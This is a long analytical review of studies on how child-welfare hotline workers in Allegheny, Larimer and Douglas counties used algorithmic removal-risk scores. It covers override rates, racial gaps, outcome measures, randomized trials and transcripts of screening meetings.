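The fault hid part of some families' histories from the model, but screeners still treated these families as more worrying. The allegations in these referrals may have been worse in ways that broad categories do not capture. But the simplest explanation is that many screeners considered the family's past, not just the allegation, even if they would have described this as judging present safety.

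### Experience and agreement with the score

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) examines whether experienced screeners used the score differently from newer ones. It covers 28,736 referrals handled by 76 screeners from December 2016 to December 2019. Eleven screeners were "senior", with at least 300 referrals before the tool's launch and at least 300 after it. Another 16 were "junior" and had never done the job without the tool. The other 49 filled in temporarily. The three groups received referrals with nearly identical average scores, between 13.0 and 13.3.

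Junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely than senior screeners' did. With other recorded features of the referral held constant, each additional point was associated with a rise in the chance of a screen-in of about 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners and 0.8 points for senior ones. The paper's estimates imply that junior screeners were about 10 percentage points less likely than senior screeners to screen in a referral at the lowest score, 1, and about 4 points less likely at the highest, 20.

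Senior screeners sent referrals to investigation more often than junior screeners did at every risk score. Compared with their junior colleagues, they departed from the score mostly by investigating families it rated as low or moderate risk. They may have heard something in those calls that a newer screener would have missed, or they may have been more cautious. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex referrals to experienced staff, which could produce the same pattern.

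Experience made no clear difference to how well screeners coped with the faulty scores. The researchers had thought it might, because veteran screeners had learned to read the records without a model.

Cheng and Chouldechova explain that they could study patterns in decisions but not their quality, because the county has no good record of actual maltreatment to compare the decisions with. Closer agreement with the score among junior staff could mean that they accepted the two-year goal, that they had fewer other skills to rely on, or that they felt less free to disagree. A manager who read it as evidence of better screening would be assuming that the score was right.

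### Accuracy at the tool's own task

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the accuracy of decisions staff made using the tool between August 2016 and May 2018 with that of a hypothetical, fully automated policy. The policy would have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and closed the other referrals. An investigation counted as accurate if the child entered care within two years or if someone reported the child again within two months. Closing a referral counted as accurate if neither happened.

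On this test the imaginary hotline was right for 51.0 percent of children and the staff for 46.5 percent. The county then sent the researchers a new dataset with more reliable identification numbers for children and a better marker for families with open cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated every calculation in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The number of child records fell from 51,750 to 35,697. The staff were now right for 50.4 percent of children and the imaginary hotline for 48.4 percent. The researchers concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate, even at the tool's own task.

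Part of the reversal may come from the cutoff score of 15, which the researchers chose partly because it would send about as many children to investigation as the staff did. In the original data, the cutoff would have sent 62 percent of Black and white children to investigation, and the staff sent 58 percent. In the corrected data, the figures are 59 and 47 percent. Most children are not removed or quickly reported again, so investigating many more of them will tend to produce more errors on this test.

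Better data also cannot show what an investigation would have led to for the children whose referrals the staff closed.

The outcome measure matters more than either problem. Under this test, a visit that makes a toddler safe counts as a mistake unless the child is later removed or reported again. Cheng and colleagues warn that such comparisons may grade workers on "a game that they are not playing." They had interviewed the same hotline staff as Kawakami and colleagues, and knew that the staff were looking for near-term danger.

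The override rate depends on which cases researchers count and which scores they use. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply that staff closed 34 percent of the referrals that displayed the mandatory notice. Cheng and Chouldechova's figures imply 37 percent for a slightly later period. Cheng and colleagues used recalculated scores instead of the ones shown on screen, and put the rate at 21 percent of children in their original data. A county that set a target for overrides would first have to decide which measure to use.

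### The 60-day tests in the 2019 evaluation

The county hired two Stanford researchers, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, to evaluate the tool independently. Their impact evaluation, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published in March 2019, compared about 31,000 children referred before the launch with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. It mainly used an interrupted time series, which compares later results with a projection of the earlier trend.

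The evaluators measured outcomes over a much shorter period than the tool does. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency took further action or if someone reported the child again within 60 days, and a decision to close as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time. By these tests, decisions to investigate became more accurate after the launch, although some of the gain faded. Decisions to close may have become slightly less accurate, mostly for children aged four to six.

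The result for that age group may have little to do with the score. When the county introduced the tool, it also stopped requiring visits for children of these ages, so office staff closed some referrals that a field worker would once have checked in person. The evaluation measures the combined effect of the tool and the accompanying policies and cannot fully separate them.

Sixty days is closer to the time frame screeners consider, so the evaluation is fairer to the staff in that respect. But it still relies partly on re-referral, which workers regarded as a poor sign of harm. If a father calls again during a custody dispute, his call makes an earlier investigation look justified and an earlier decision to close look mistaken, though in either case it may have nothing to do with whether the child was harmed.

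The evaluation found that the tool's launch halted a decline in the share of children whom the county investigated. Among the 11 screeners who handled many referrals both before and after it, the evaluation found no significant change in consistency, though the sample was probably too small to detect one. The gain in accuracy for investigated children was larger or longer-lasting for white children than for Black children.

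### Racial gaps in screening

Researchers can compare the shares of Black and white children whom staff investigate, and they need a standard only to judge whether any gap is justified. The studies also compare different things.

| Study | Before the tool | Staff using the tool | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 68% and 59%, a gap of 9 points | 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 | 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 |
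| Stapleton and colleagues | 50.5% and 42.7%, a gap of 7.8 points | 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 | 67.9% and 50.0%, a gap of 17.9 |

Each cell gives the screen-in rate for Black children first, then the rate for white children, or for all other children in the study by Fogliato and colleagues. In both studies, the score alone would have produced a much wider gap than the staff did. The cutoff of 15 exaggerates the difference somewhat, because it gave one of the widest gaps of any cutoff Cheng and colleagues tried in the original data. But the staff's gap was narrower than the score's at every cutoff from 10 to 20. Fogliato and colleagues set their hypothetical policy to investigate the same overall share of families as the staff, and it still produced a wider gap than the staff's.

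A supervisor told Cheng and colleagues that narrowing the racial gap was "not the intention, just the outcome," and few workers had aimed for it. Workers mostly attributed the change to discounting old records and contact with public services when they overrode the score. Both are more common among Black families in the county.

The county had credited the tool itself with reducing disparities. The GroupLens blog post *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, by one of the researchers, discusses how the tool's recommendations could lead staff to decisions with a smaller racial gap than the recommendations had.

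Rittenhouse and colleagues offer a way to answer this in the 2026 journal version of their paper. It covers 79,725 GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, a much longer period than the other studies cover. The county contracted two of the three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, to build the AFST. Both still work with the county on other projects and disclose interests in a data-analytics consulting company.

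Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Introducing the tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. The effect was largest for scores of 18 to 20, where it cut a 9.2-point gap by 6.0 points. Across all referrals, the gap fell sharply in the launch year and then partly returned, but the reduction lasted for referrals with the highest scores.

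Both sets of results can be true. More Black children than white children have high scores, so a hotline that followed the score alone would investigate more Black children and widen the overall racial gap. But among families with the same high score, staff had been closing more of the referrals about white families. A default that applies to everyone above 17 makes those decisions more alike, so it can narrow the gap among families with equal scores.

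This explanation depends on the default decision. Grimon and Mills also found a narrower racial gap in Colorado, but it was among children with low scores, in a county where no score triggers a default.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that racial gaps varied less from screener to screener after the launch. They had 29 screeners with at least 20 referrals in each period, compared with 11 in the 2019 evaluation, which may be why they could detect a change that the evaluators could not.

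Researchers disagree about how much of the gap comes from race itself. For February to December 2019, after the county had fixed the fault, Cheng and Chouldechova found a gap of 5.5 points among families with the same score, but it almost disappeared once they accounted for the detailed allegation and other features of the referral. That suggests screeners were not reacting directly to race. However, if callers describe Black families in more alarming terms, accounting for the allegation also hides the effect of their bias.

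### Errors measured by removal

Rittenhouse and colleagues next looked at whether any child on a referral was removed from home within three months. Before the launch, removal was 3.7 percentage points more common on referrals involving Black children, and the tool reduced this gap by about half. As a check, they subtracted the change in the gap among CPS referrals, which the county investigates whatever the score. This gave a similar reduction of 1.7 points, but the estimate is less certain because it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

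Investigators do not see the score, so the tool must have changed removals by changing which families they visited. The paper's evidence suggests that it led them to visit more white families at high risk of removal. People who think those children needed protection will see this as progress, but people who think the county removes too many children may see a harm distributed more fairly.

To judge whether screening improved, the study counted two kinds of error. A false negative was a closed referral involving a child who entered foster care within six months. A false positive was an investigation with no foster care placement in that time or, in a second version, with no confirmed allegation. The figures below are shares of all GPS referrals.

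| Error | White children, before and after | Black children, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, then placement within six months | 1.5%, 1.2% | 3.0%, 2.7% |
| Investigated, no placement within six months | 37.0%, 35.6% | 42.8%, 41.2% |
| Investigated, no confirmed allegation | 21.7%, 17.8% | 24.8%, 20.2% |

All three errors became less common for both groups, and the authors conclude that the tool probably made children of both races better off. Six months is a fairer test of a hotline decision than two years. But the outcome measured is still placement, which gives the tool an advantage over anyone with a different aim. In an endnote, the authors acknowledge assuming that the agency removes only children who have been maltreated. They accept that this is sometimes untrue, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often such mistakes occur.

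Part of the improvement also follows from the paper's definition of errors. Because only a closed referral can be a false negative, a rule that sends more high-scoring families to investigation will almost automatically reduce false negatives among them, and will add investigations that end without a placement. The paper finds both effects among the highest scores. The results for low and moderate scores are more informative, because fewer of those investigations ended without a placement while missed placements stayed about as common as before. This suggests that staff gave up some visits that would not have led to a removal, although some of those visits may have helped families in other ways.

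Confirmed allegations seem to be a measure closer to the screener's concern, and by that measure false positives fell at every level of risk. False positives rose over the same period among CPS referrals, so a general trend toward confirming more allegations does not explain the fall. But the tool's designers had rejected confirmed maltreatment as a target for the model, and if confirmation is too weak a measure to train a model on, it is also a weak measure of the model's success.

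### Hospital records and household scores

The designers' best answer to doubts about placement is that high scores are linked to later hospital visits for injuries, since hospital staff do not decide who enters foster care.

The link is useful for comparing large groups but not very useful for judging one referral. If the designers' estimate for deaths and near-fatal injuries held across the whole scale, children with a score of 20 would have about 1.4 more such cases per 1,000 than children with a score of 1. An association with later injuries also doesn't show how many of them occurred within days of the call.

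Much of what worries a screener never produces a hospital injury record, and that can include serious neglect. For example, Cheng and colleagues watched a screener handle a report about a 15-year-old who had not seen a dentist in five years and needed nine root canals and seven fillings.

The comparison tests the score, not supervisors' decisions to override it. Supervisors close only some high-scoring referrals, and they may choose the safer ones. To judge the overrides, researchers would have to compare injuries among children whose referrals supervisors closed with injuries among similar children whose referrals the county investigated.

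The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that does statistical work on human rights, have also questioned the tool's design in a published audit. One consequential design choice is to show the screener only the highest score of any child in the home. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that referrals involving Black children tend to include more children, so this rule has a racial effect even if the model is equally accurate for every child.

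Larger families are more likely to reach the default because only one child needs to score 18 or more. If each child had a 20 percent chance of doing so, independently of any siblings, a family with one child would have a 20 percent chance of reaching the default, and a family with three children would have a 49 percent chance. The real difference is smaller because siblings share much of their history.

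The rule also makes the score a poorer match for the screener's question. A teacher may call about an eight-year-old when the high score belongs to a teenage brother, and the screener sees only one number and cannot tell whose it is. A default based on that number might still be sensible, because an investigator will see the whole household, but the number does not estimate the risk to the child the teacher called about.

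The designers' published reply to concerns about bias focuses mostly on results. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that fears about equity should not automatically rule out a tool, since racial gaps narrowed after Allegheny adopted this one, but they caution other agencies against assuming the same effect. Narrower gaps are a good reason to doubt that the tool made decisions more unequal, but they don't establish that the household rule is fair, since a different rule might have narrowed the gaps further.

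### Judging an override

The records can establish that decisions moved toward the score, with the largest shift where the county had set a default, and that racial gaps did not widen overall. They can also show which screeners and families the change affected. These findings don't depend on what one thinks the hotline is for.

Placement records can't establish whether a particular override served the child's near-term safety. Suppose a supervisor closes a referral with a score of 19 because nothing in the call suggests danger, and the child enters care a year later. The placement confirms the forecast, but the supervisor may have been right that the child was safe that week. If the child never enters care, the supervisor may have been right, or the family may have hidden its problems.

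The county does have one record that bears more directly on the supervisor's question, the safety rating that screeners give before they see the score. Researchers could check whether the high-scoring referrals that supervisors closed were mostly ones screeners had rated as safe, and then look for injuries or emergency visits in the following month. Very few among the closed referrals would support the view that staff were competently pursuing a different goal, while many would make the complaint that they were overlooking danger much stronger.

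Even this test would leave some doubt, because serious injuries are rare and many kinds of neglect leave no medical record. Supervisors also choose which referrals to close, so the closed and investigated groups differ in ways the files do not capture. The test could not show whether a visit could have prevented an injury after a closed referral, or whether a visit was necessary when a month without an injury followed an investigation.

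## Randomized trials and recorded meetings in Colorado

The Allegheny studies compare decisions before and after August 2016, and most judge those decisions by placement or re-referral. Two Colorado counties instead randomly selected which referrals staff would discuss with the risk score visible. In one of the two trials, the researchers then looked for harm in hospital records, which were not used to train the model.

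### The Larimer County trial

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in Larimer County from November 1, 2020 to March 29, 2022. It covered 4,681 children named on 2,832 referrals. The tool's developers randomly assigned each household to one of two groups the first time it was reported during the trial. Teams could look up the removal-risk score when they discussed a household in the intervention group. For a household in the control group, the same screen showed no score, and the note-taker usually recorded that. Households kept their assignment if they were reported again, so children in the control group were not supposed to get a score later.

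Nobody had to use the tool, but teams wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the discussions where they could see it. The results measure the effect of making the score available, whether or not a team looked at it.

The hospital records covered the whole state. Before the trial, the researchers registered the kinds of visit they would count, all of which previous research had linked to maltreatment. They started counting 30 days after a household's assignment, because an investigation can itself lead to a child seeing a doctor about an untreated problem. The main results therefore leave out the first weeks after the call, the period many screeners worry about most. The effects were similar when the researchers counted from the first day.

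### Fewer hospital visits

Children whose teams had access to the score later had fewer hospital visits of every kind in the table. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per child, control group | Change with access to the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
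| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Emergency visit that routine care might have prevented | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure or use | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment diagnosed by a hospital | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

The trial's best-known result is a fall in injury visits, estimated at 32 percent in a conference abstract in the American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024), 29 percent in the 2025 version of the paper and 21 percent in the February 2026 version. The latest figure means about three fewer injury visits per 100 children. Its margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent.

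Part of the uncertainty comes from the short follow-up. Children referred in the last months of the trial had little time to turn up in hospital records. Among the 3,431 children referred in the first year, the estimated effects are larger, and several are statistically significant. But the authors had not preregistered this subsample, and the main results in the 2026 version use all 4,681 children.

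None of the six results in the table is significant at the usual level on its own. Combining them into a single "harm index" gives a fall of 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on this index than other children. The authors had registered the components of the index but not how they would combine them. Several other ways of combining them give similar results, although a simple count of relevant visits falls by 13 percent (p = 0.10).

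The index also points to a larger effect on the worst-off children. In the control group, 1.5 percent of children were in the top one percent of the whole sample for harm, compared with about 0.6 percent in the intervention group. Most children with a hospital diagnosis of maltreatment were in this top group. This analysis was also not registered.

For 11 percent of the children in the intervention group, workers tried to open the score and found it temporarily unavailable. These children did no better than the control group, which supports the result. Families whose workers could see the score used hospitals about as much overall as other families, so the fall in injuries doesn't seem to come from parents avoiding doctors.

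The developers accidentally overwrote some of the random assignments in the first months, and the researchers had to drop 238 children. An attempted repair moved another 80 children from the control group to the intervention group, and it made large sibling groups without a listed mother more likely to get a score. The researchers disclose these problems, adjust for family size, and report that the main result still holds in tests of the other problems. The errors are still another reason to treat a p-value of 0.046 with caution. The study is also part of a research program led by two of the AFST's designers, although the hospital data came from an outside body.

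In the agency's own records, access to the score had no detectable effect on removals or re-referrals. The trial was too small to rule out an effect on removals, since it had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15 percent change. Re-referrals fell by 5 percent, which was not statistically significant. Those from the police, whose reports investigators often confirm, fell by 12.5 percent, and those from schools rose by 7.6 percent, but chance could easily explain both changes. An evaluator who had used only this kind of record, as most Allegheny studies do, would probably have concluded that the tool did not benefit children.

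### Better choices at the same score

Larimer's teams investigated about 30 percent of referrals with or without the score, so these results did not come from investigating more families. In the control group, they investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, and access to the score hardly changed that, so the results did not come from a shift toward high-scoring children either.

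Grimon and Mills have withdrawn a finding reported in the 2024 abstract, that workers with the tool investigated more low-scoring children and fewer high-scoring ones. They traced it to 544 children whose referrals went to overflow meetings, where staff never opened the tool, and removed those children from the sample.

Teams have good reasons not to prioritize families with high scores. The current allegation largely determines whether the law requires or permits an investigation. Another investigation might also add little, because many high-scoring families already have an open case, and 30 percent of the children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year.

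The evidence that the teams with the score chose better comes from the children they did not investigate. Random assignment means that the two groups would have suffered about the same harm without any visits. In an example with invented numbers, each group has 100 children, 10 of whom would be injured without a visit, and the teams investigate 30 children in each group. If the teams without the score pick three of those 10 and the teams with it pick five, there will be seven injuries among the children passed over in the first group and five in the second. A researcher who sees fewer injuries among the children not investigated can therefore infer that the teams with the score found more of the endangered children.

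Finding them reduces harm only if the visits help. If visits prevent half of the injuries among those visited, the first group ends up with 8.5 injuries and the second with 7.5. If visits prevent none, both groups have 10.

In the trial, children whose referrals the teams closed had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score. The difference was nearly, but not quite, statistically significant. Investigators recorded injuries in about 11 percent of investigated children when the team had the score and in 6 percent when it did not. Investigators did not normally know the score, so they were probably meeting different families rather than looking harder. Among children with scores of 16 or more, teams with the score were also better at picking out those who had recently been to hospital for reasons associated with maltreatment, even though the teams could not see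 medical records.

The children with a score of 20 show most clearly how a score can help even when teams do not follow it. In the control group, the children whose referrals the teams closed later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. With the score available, the teams closed about as many of these referrals, but the children in them were only about 0.1 standard deviations above average. Because these children all had the same score, the teams must have used other information to decide which of them to visit.

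This finding is relevant to Allegheny's rule for high scores. A default that sends every child with a score of 20 to investigation would have caught a good deal of harm in Larimer's control group. By the study's estimate, once the teams had the score and could use it as they liked, the same rule would have added many visits for little further benefit. That estimate is based on few children, and the fall in harm among them has a p-value of 0.07.

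### What the score drew attention to

Grimon and Mills think the score helped by letting the teams concentrate on what it left out. A worker who has to piece together a family's history from a dozen old reports has less time to think about the new report. The score condenses that history into a number, so the worker can ask what has changed since and who is looking after the child now.

To test this idea, they analyzed the notes that teams wrote during their discussions. They trained a language model on notes from about 11,000 referrals to sort the notes into 131 topics, then checked whether the topics could be used to predict if a team had access to the score. These predictions were only slightly better than chance. Given one discussion with the score and one without, the topics would correctly indicate which was which about 55 percent of the time.

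The researchers then searched the notes for particular words. When the score was available, the share of children whose notes mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59 to 63 percent. The share whose notes included words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose from 65 to 69 percent. The second increase is statistically significant, and the first falls just short of significance.

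These results fit the explanation but are only a weak test of it. The list of time words contains both "current" and "history", so an increase could mean that the teams thought more about the new allegation, or just that a score based on history led them to talk more about history. Notes are also an incomplete record of a conversation, and their detail varied a lot between meetings.

The pattern of benefits is more persuasive. Nearly all of the fall in harm occurred among complicated referrals. The harm index was about 0.1 standard deviations lower with the score when the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", and no different when they didn't. The same contrast appeared between discussions that lasted at least 15 minutes and shorter ones. If workers gain from having the history summarized, they should gain most when there is a lot to sort out.

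A simpler possible explanation is that seeing any number on the screen reminded teams to slow down and look at the family's past. The effects on discussions and decisions varied with the score, which suggests that teams paid some attention to its value. But Grimon and Mills can't rule out this explanation, because the trial had no group that saw a reminder without a score.

### The comparison with an algorithm-only rule

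Grimon and Mills also ask whether the county would have done better to let the model decide. The law did not allow them to test this on real families, so they estimated the result from the control group. They ranked those children by score and considered a rule of investigating the top 30 percent, the same share that the teams investigated.

When the rule and the team would have made the same decision, the researchers could use the child's actual outcome. When the team investigated a child but the rule would not have, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favors the rule. When the rule would have investigated a child but the team did not, nobody knows how much a visit would have helped, so the researchers tried a range of values.

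For most plausible values, children did better when teams had the score than they would have under the rule, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The paper's abstract says that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation, a stronger claim than the figures on children's health support. However, the assumption is generous to the rule, and a more realistic one would strengthen the paper's case by making the rule look worse.

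The evidence on whom each method would investigate is stronger because it doesn't require guessing any outcomes. The rule would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did on their own, without clearly protecting the children in those families any better.

The results on race are more striking but less certain. In the control group, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. When teams had access to the score, the gap almost disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest subgroup in this comparison had 23. Access to the score also seemed to narrow the gaps in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged children by half or more. Earlier versions of the paper reported these reductions as highly significant, but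 the authors later found an error in how their statistical software had run the test, and the reductions are no longer distinguishable from zero.

### The Douglas County trial

Douglas County adopted a similar score before Larimer did. The Centre for Social Data Analytics (2020), which built both tools, found in its feasibility study that Douglas staff had been closing a large share of the highest-scoring referrals and investigating a large share of the lowest-scoring ones. The same observation had worried managers in Allegheny. It implies that a good tool should bring decisions into line with scores, which did not happen in Larimer.

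Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman tested the Douglas tool in a separate randomized trial, published in the *Journal of Human Resources* in 2025 as *Algorithms and Decision-Making*. They examined whether access to the score changed decisions to investigate, the time decisions took, later re-referrals and foster care placements.

Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three of the trial's authors, report that workers with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals and no less likely to close low-risk ones. They suggest that workers may have feared missing a child in danger more than investigating a family needlessly. Grimon and Mills, describing a 2022 version of the same study, add that team discussions became slightly shorter.

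The trial could provide little evidence on whether children were better off. The pandemic disrupted it, and it assigned the score to teams one day at a time rather than to households for the whole trial. A family that was referred again could therefore move from one group to the other. If half of the teams had the score on any given day, half of the families first discussed without it would be discussed with it on their second referral. Over time, the two groups become more alike in their exposure to the tool, which makes any difference in children's outcomes over the next year harder to detect. Assignment by day still works well for studying the decision made at each meeting.

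In Douglas, workers' decisions moved slightly toward the score, with no clear evidence of how this affected children. In Larimer, workers' decisions did not move toward the score, and children there had fewer hospital visits. The Douglas results don't contradict Larimer's, because the Douglas trial did not measure hospital visits and could not have detected a modest effect on the outcomes it did measure.

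In the Northampton County trial by Baron and colleagues, supervisors did respond to high scores, and they changed their decisions little for lower-risk children. They work at a later stage, when an investigator can report on the home and they can respond with services or a placement. A Larimer team that saw a high score could only send an investigator, sometimes to a family that another investigator had just visited.

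### Inside the Douglas meetings

Trials measure what happened after a team had access to a score, but they don't record what anyone said about it. Douglas County allowed researchers to film its screening meetings soon after it introduced the tool. They filmed 52 meetings, and 41 of the recordings survived, covering 207 referrals. Eiermann and colleagues worked from full transcripts, so unlike the Allegheny interviewers, they did not have to rely on what workers remembered or chose to report. The trial gave only some of the teams access to the score.

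The groups, called RED teams for "read, evaluate and direct", spent an average of about 12 minutes on each referral, with a range of one to 40 minutes. They reviewed the family's record, read the new report and discussed what to do. Teams with access to the tool were supposed to open the score only after this first discussion and then consider it in the final decision.

When the score supported the team's view, workers accepted it and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. One worker remarked that a low score after a decision to close a referral "makes sense".

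Scores in the middle of the range were of little use to the workers. One team that could not decide about a complicated referral looked up the score, but it was an 8 and did not help. A worker in another meeting called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as useless. Workers have to choose between investigating a referral and closing it, and a middling score does not seem to support either choice.

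The screen also displayed the percentage of children with each score who were later removed from home. In Douglas, this was below 5 percent for scores under 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. A team could have used these figures to decide what level of risk justified a visit, but the transcripts contain no discussion of them. Larimer's workers also seem to have ignored this information.

This matters because only the percentages in the display stated what the tool predicted. A worker may take a score of 20, the highest possible, to mean the greatest danger. The statement "35 percent of these children enter foster care within two years" is harder to confuse with danger this week. It also makes clear that most children with the highest score stay at home.

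### Explaining the score away

Teams discussed the tool longest when its score surprised them. Workers then looked for reasons the score might be wrong and rarely considered whether their own judgment might be mistaken.

Several workers argued that the score reflected the past. One team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the concerns in the record were old and the agency had already investigated them. Another team discussed a mother who had injured her child in a fight. A worker said the team would have sent an investigator regardless of the family's record, and guessed that without that record the score "would be a 1", because the tool had no information about the injury.

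The workers also thought the tool gave too much weight to some facts, particularly parents' drinking. They wanted to know whether the drinking affected the child, for example because a parent drove drunk with the child in the car. In one case, the report mentioned that the parents had been sober for two weeks, which the tool could not take into account.

Other explanations drew on knowledge of the family or of local services. Four times, a team justified closing a referral by saying that the family was already in contact with social workers or that someone had already referred the parents to a substance-abuse counselor. A team dismissed another score as inflated because it counted old allegations against a biological parent and not the new step-parent. The child was temporarily living with the step-parent and did not stay overnight with the biological parent.

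Much of this reasoning was sound. The workers were right that the tool did not use the current report, and a visit may be pointless if someone from the agency is already seeing the family. But some of it was based on mistakes. Workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the Douglas model, unlike Allegheny's, had no criminal-justice data. Some admitted they had not read the training material. Because they looked for flaws only in scores they disagreed with, they could have dismissed correct warnings as easily as misleading ones.

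The researchers found two occasions when a high score changed a decision. In the first, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker went back to the cuts described in the report, which might have come from scratching, though nobody could rule out abuse. In the second, a team was going to close a report of sexual abuse because the agency already had an open referral about the child. A score of 20 made one worker uneasy, and the team asked the colleagues handling the open referral to look into the new concern as well.

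In both cases, the team went back to the allegation after seeing the score. Nobody argued that the child should get a visit because removal was likely. Two cases prove very little, but this is how the score would work if Grimon and Mills are right about attention. Such cases may also explain the modest result of the Douglas trial, since investigations of high-risk referrals would rise slightly if teams occasionally changed their minds after a high score.

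### What a missing association can show

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to investigate referrals with higher scores, and found no statistically significant association. They take this to confirm that the scores rarely led workers to reconsider.

The test is weaker evidence than the transcripts, partly because the sample is small. Within the margin of error, a referral with a score ten points higher could have had anywhere from about 60 percent lower to about 80 percent higher odds of an investigation.

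A tool may influence decisions even when its scores show no association with them. In Larimer, scores and decisions were about equally unrelated with and without the tool, yet the teams with the tool chose different children. Decisions could also follow the scores in an office where nobody had seen them, if workers and the model both gave weight to a long history. To find out whether a score influences decisions, researchers have to compare teams that see it with teams that don't, as the two trials did.

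The transcripts can show that workers rarely changed a stated decision after seeing the score. They are less suited to detecting the effect of expecting a score. A team that expected one in a few minutes might read the history more or less carefully without anyone remarking on it.

### Why the two counties may have differred

The two counties used similar tools. Both predicted removal within two years, showed a number from 1 to 20, and left out the current allegation. Teams made decisions together in both counties. One difference in routine could explain a lot.

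| | Larimer County | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|
| When the team saw the score | After hearing the allegation, before the main discussion | After a first discussion and assessment |
| Who or what the researchers randomized | Households, for the whole trial | Teams, for each meeting |
| Effect on decisions | Same number of investigations, apparently better chosen | Slightly more investigations of high-risk referrals |
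| Evidence on harm to children | Fewer hospital visits | Too little data to tell |

Teams in Larimer County saw the score while they were still deciding, which is when it can help if it works by directing attention. Teams in Douglas County had usually reached a view before they saw the score, so they took it as a judgment on that view, which they could welcome or dispute. Allegheny County's procedure is closer to Douglas's, because screeners there rate the referral for risk and safety before they run the tool.

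Nobody has tested this explanation. The counties also differed in their families, their workload and when they were studied. The Douglas recordings come from the tool's first months, and workers might later have become more skilled with it or more dismissive of it. The Larimer benefit may also be smaller than it looks, which would leave less of a difference to explain.

Showing workers the score only after they have committed to a view makes them less likely to defer to it. This is a reasonable precaution when the score predicts something other than what they are deciding. An agency that introduces the score earlier in the discussion may get more use from it, but its workers may also defer to it too much. Larimer seems to have avoided that problem, since its supervisors could still explain correctly at the end of the trial that the tool summarized history and did not measure every kind of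 future risk.

### The objections heard in Allegheny

Some of Allegheny's hotline workers objected on principle to using a two-year forecast to screen children. Eiermann and colleagues found that workers in Douglas complained about particular scores, but nobody in the transcripts disputed the use of such a tool or treated it as a threat to their authority.

Differences in method account for some of this. The Allegheny researchers sat beside workers and asked them what they thought. The Douglas recordings captured people trying to get through a list of referrals, and a worker with 12 minutes for each family has little reason to debate what screening is for. The Douglas workers also knew they were on camera. One explained the cameras to a colleague by saying "this is why they're watching us". They joked and chatted freely enough that the researchers doubt they were censoring themselves, but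 people might still wait until later to openly oppose a tool that management had just introduced.

The setting probably mattered more. In Douglas, the score came with no default decision, so a team that thought the score irrelevant could say so and carry on. Workers in Allegheny had to justify departures from the default in writing and knew that analysts were reviewing how often they departed from it. People have more reason to object to a forecast when it can be used to override them. The one Douglas team that worried about a supervisor reversing its decision "because of the score" was responding to the same kind of pressure.

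Differences in training are a less convincing explanation. Douglas staff had a three-hour session that covered what the score was based on and that it did not require any action. Allegheny's launch training was much the same, although many of the staff interviewed there had joined later and understood the tool poorly. But the Douglas workers also understood it poorly within months of their training, and they did not object to it on principle. Knowing more about the tool might have corrected some of their guesses, but it would not have settled whether a two-year forecast belonged in the decision.

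The complaints in the two studies were more alike than the studies' conclusions suggest. A Douglas worker dismissed a score of 19 because the family's problems were "from the past." An Allegheny supervisor who cared only about present safety made the same distinction, but as a general rule rather than about one family. If a county hears no objections to its tool, its staff may accept the tool's target, or they may be free to ignore the tool.

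### The comparison that neither trial made

Both Colorado trials compared a removal score with no score. The Larimer results suggest that a score can help workers who are trying to prevent harm even when it predicts something other than harm. Because neither trial tested a score for another outcome, such as injury within a month, they don't show whether a score closer to the workers' own aim would have helped more.

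If the Larimer score helped by summarizing history so that workers could concentrate on the present, a score for immediate danger might have competed with their judgment instead of complementing it. Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool's narrowness was an advantage because workers knew exactly which information only they had. If the score instead mainly reminded workers to look at the family's past, what it predicted would hardly matter.

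Settling this would take a large trial, because the difference between two scores is likely to be smaller than the difference between a score and none. If it were half as large, researchers would need about four times as many children to have the same chance of detecting it. That would be nearly 19,000 children, and enrolling them at Larimer's rate would take more than five years.

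## The same gap in other social services

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from child-abuse hotlines, where workers have minutes to make a decision that may lead to an investigation the family never asked for. Staff in housing offices, job centers and foster-care agencies usually meet the people they decide about, and they mostly decide who gets help. Researchers have found that these workers also have trouble with tools that measure something other than what they are trying to decide.

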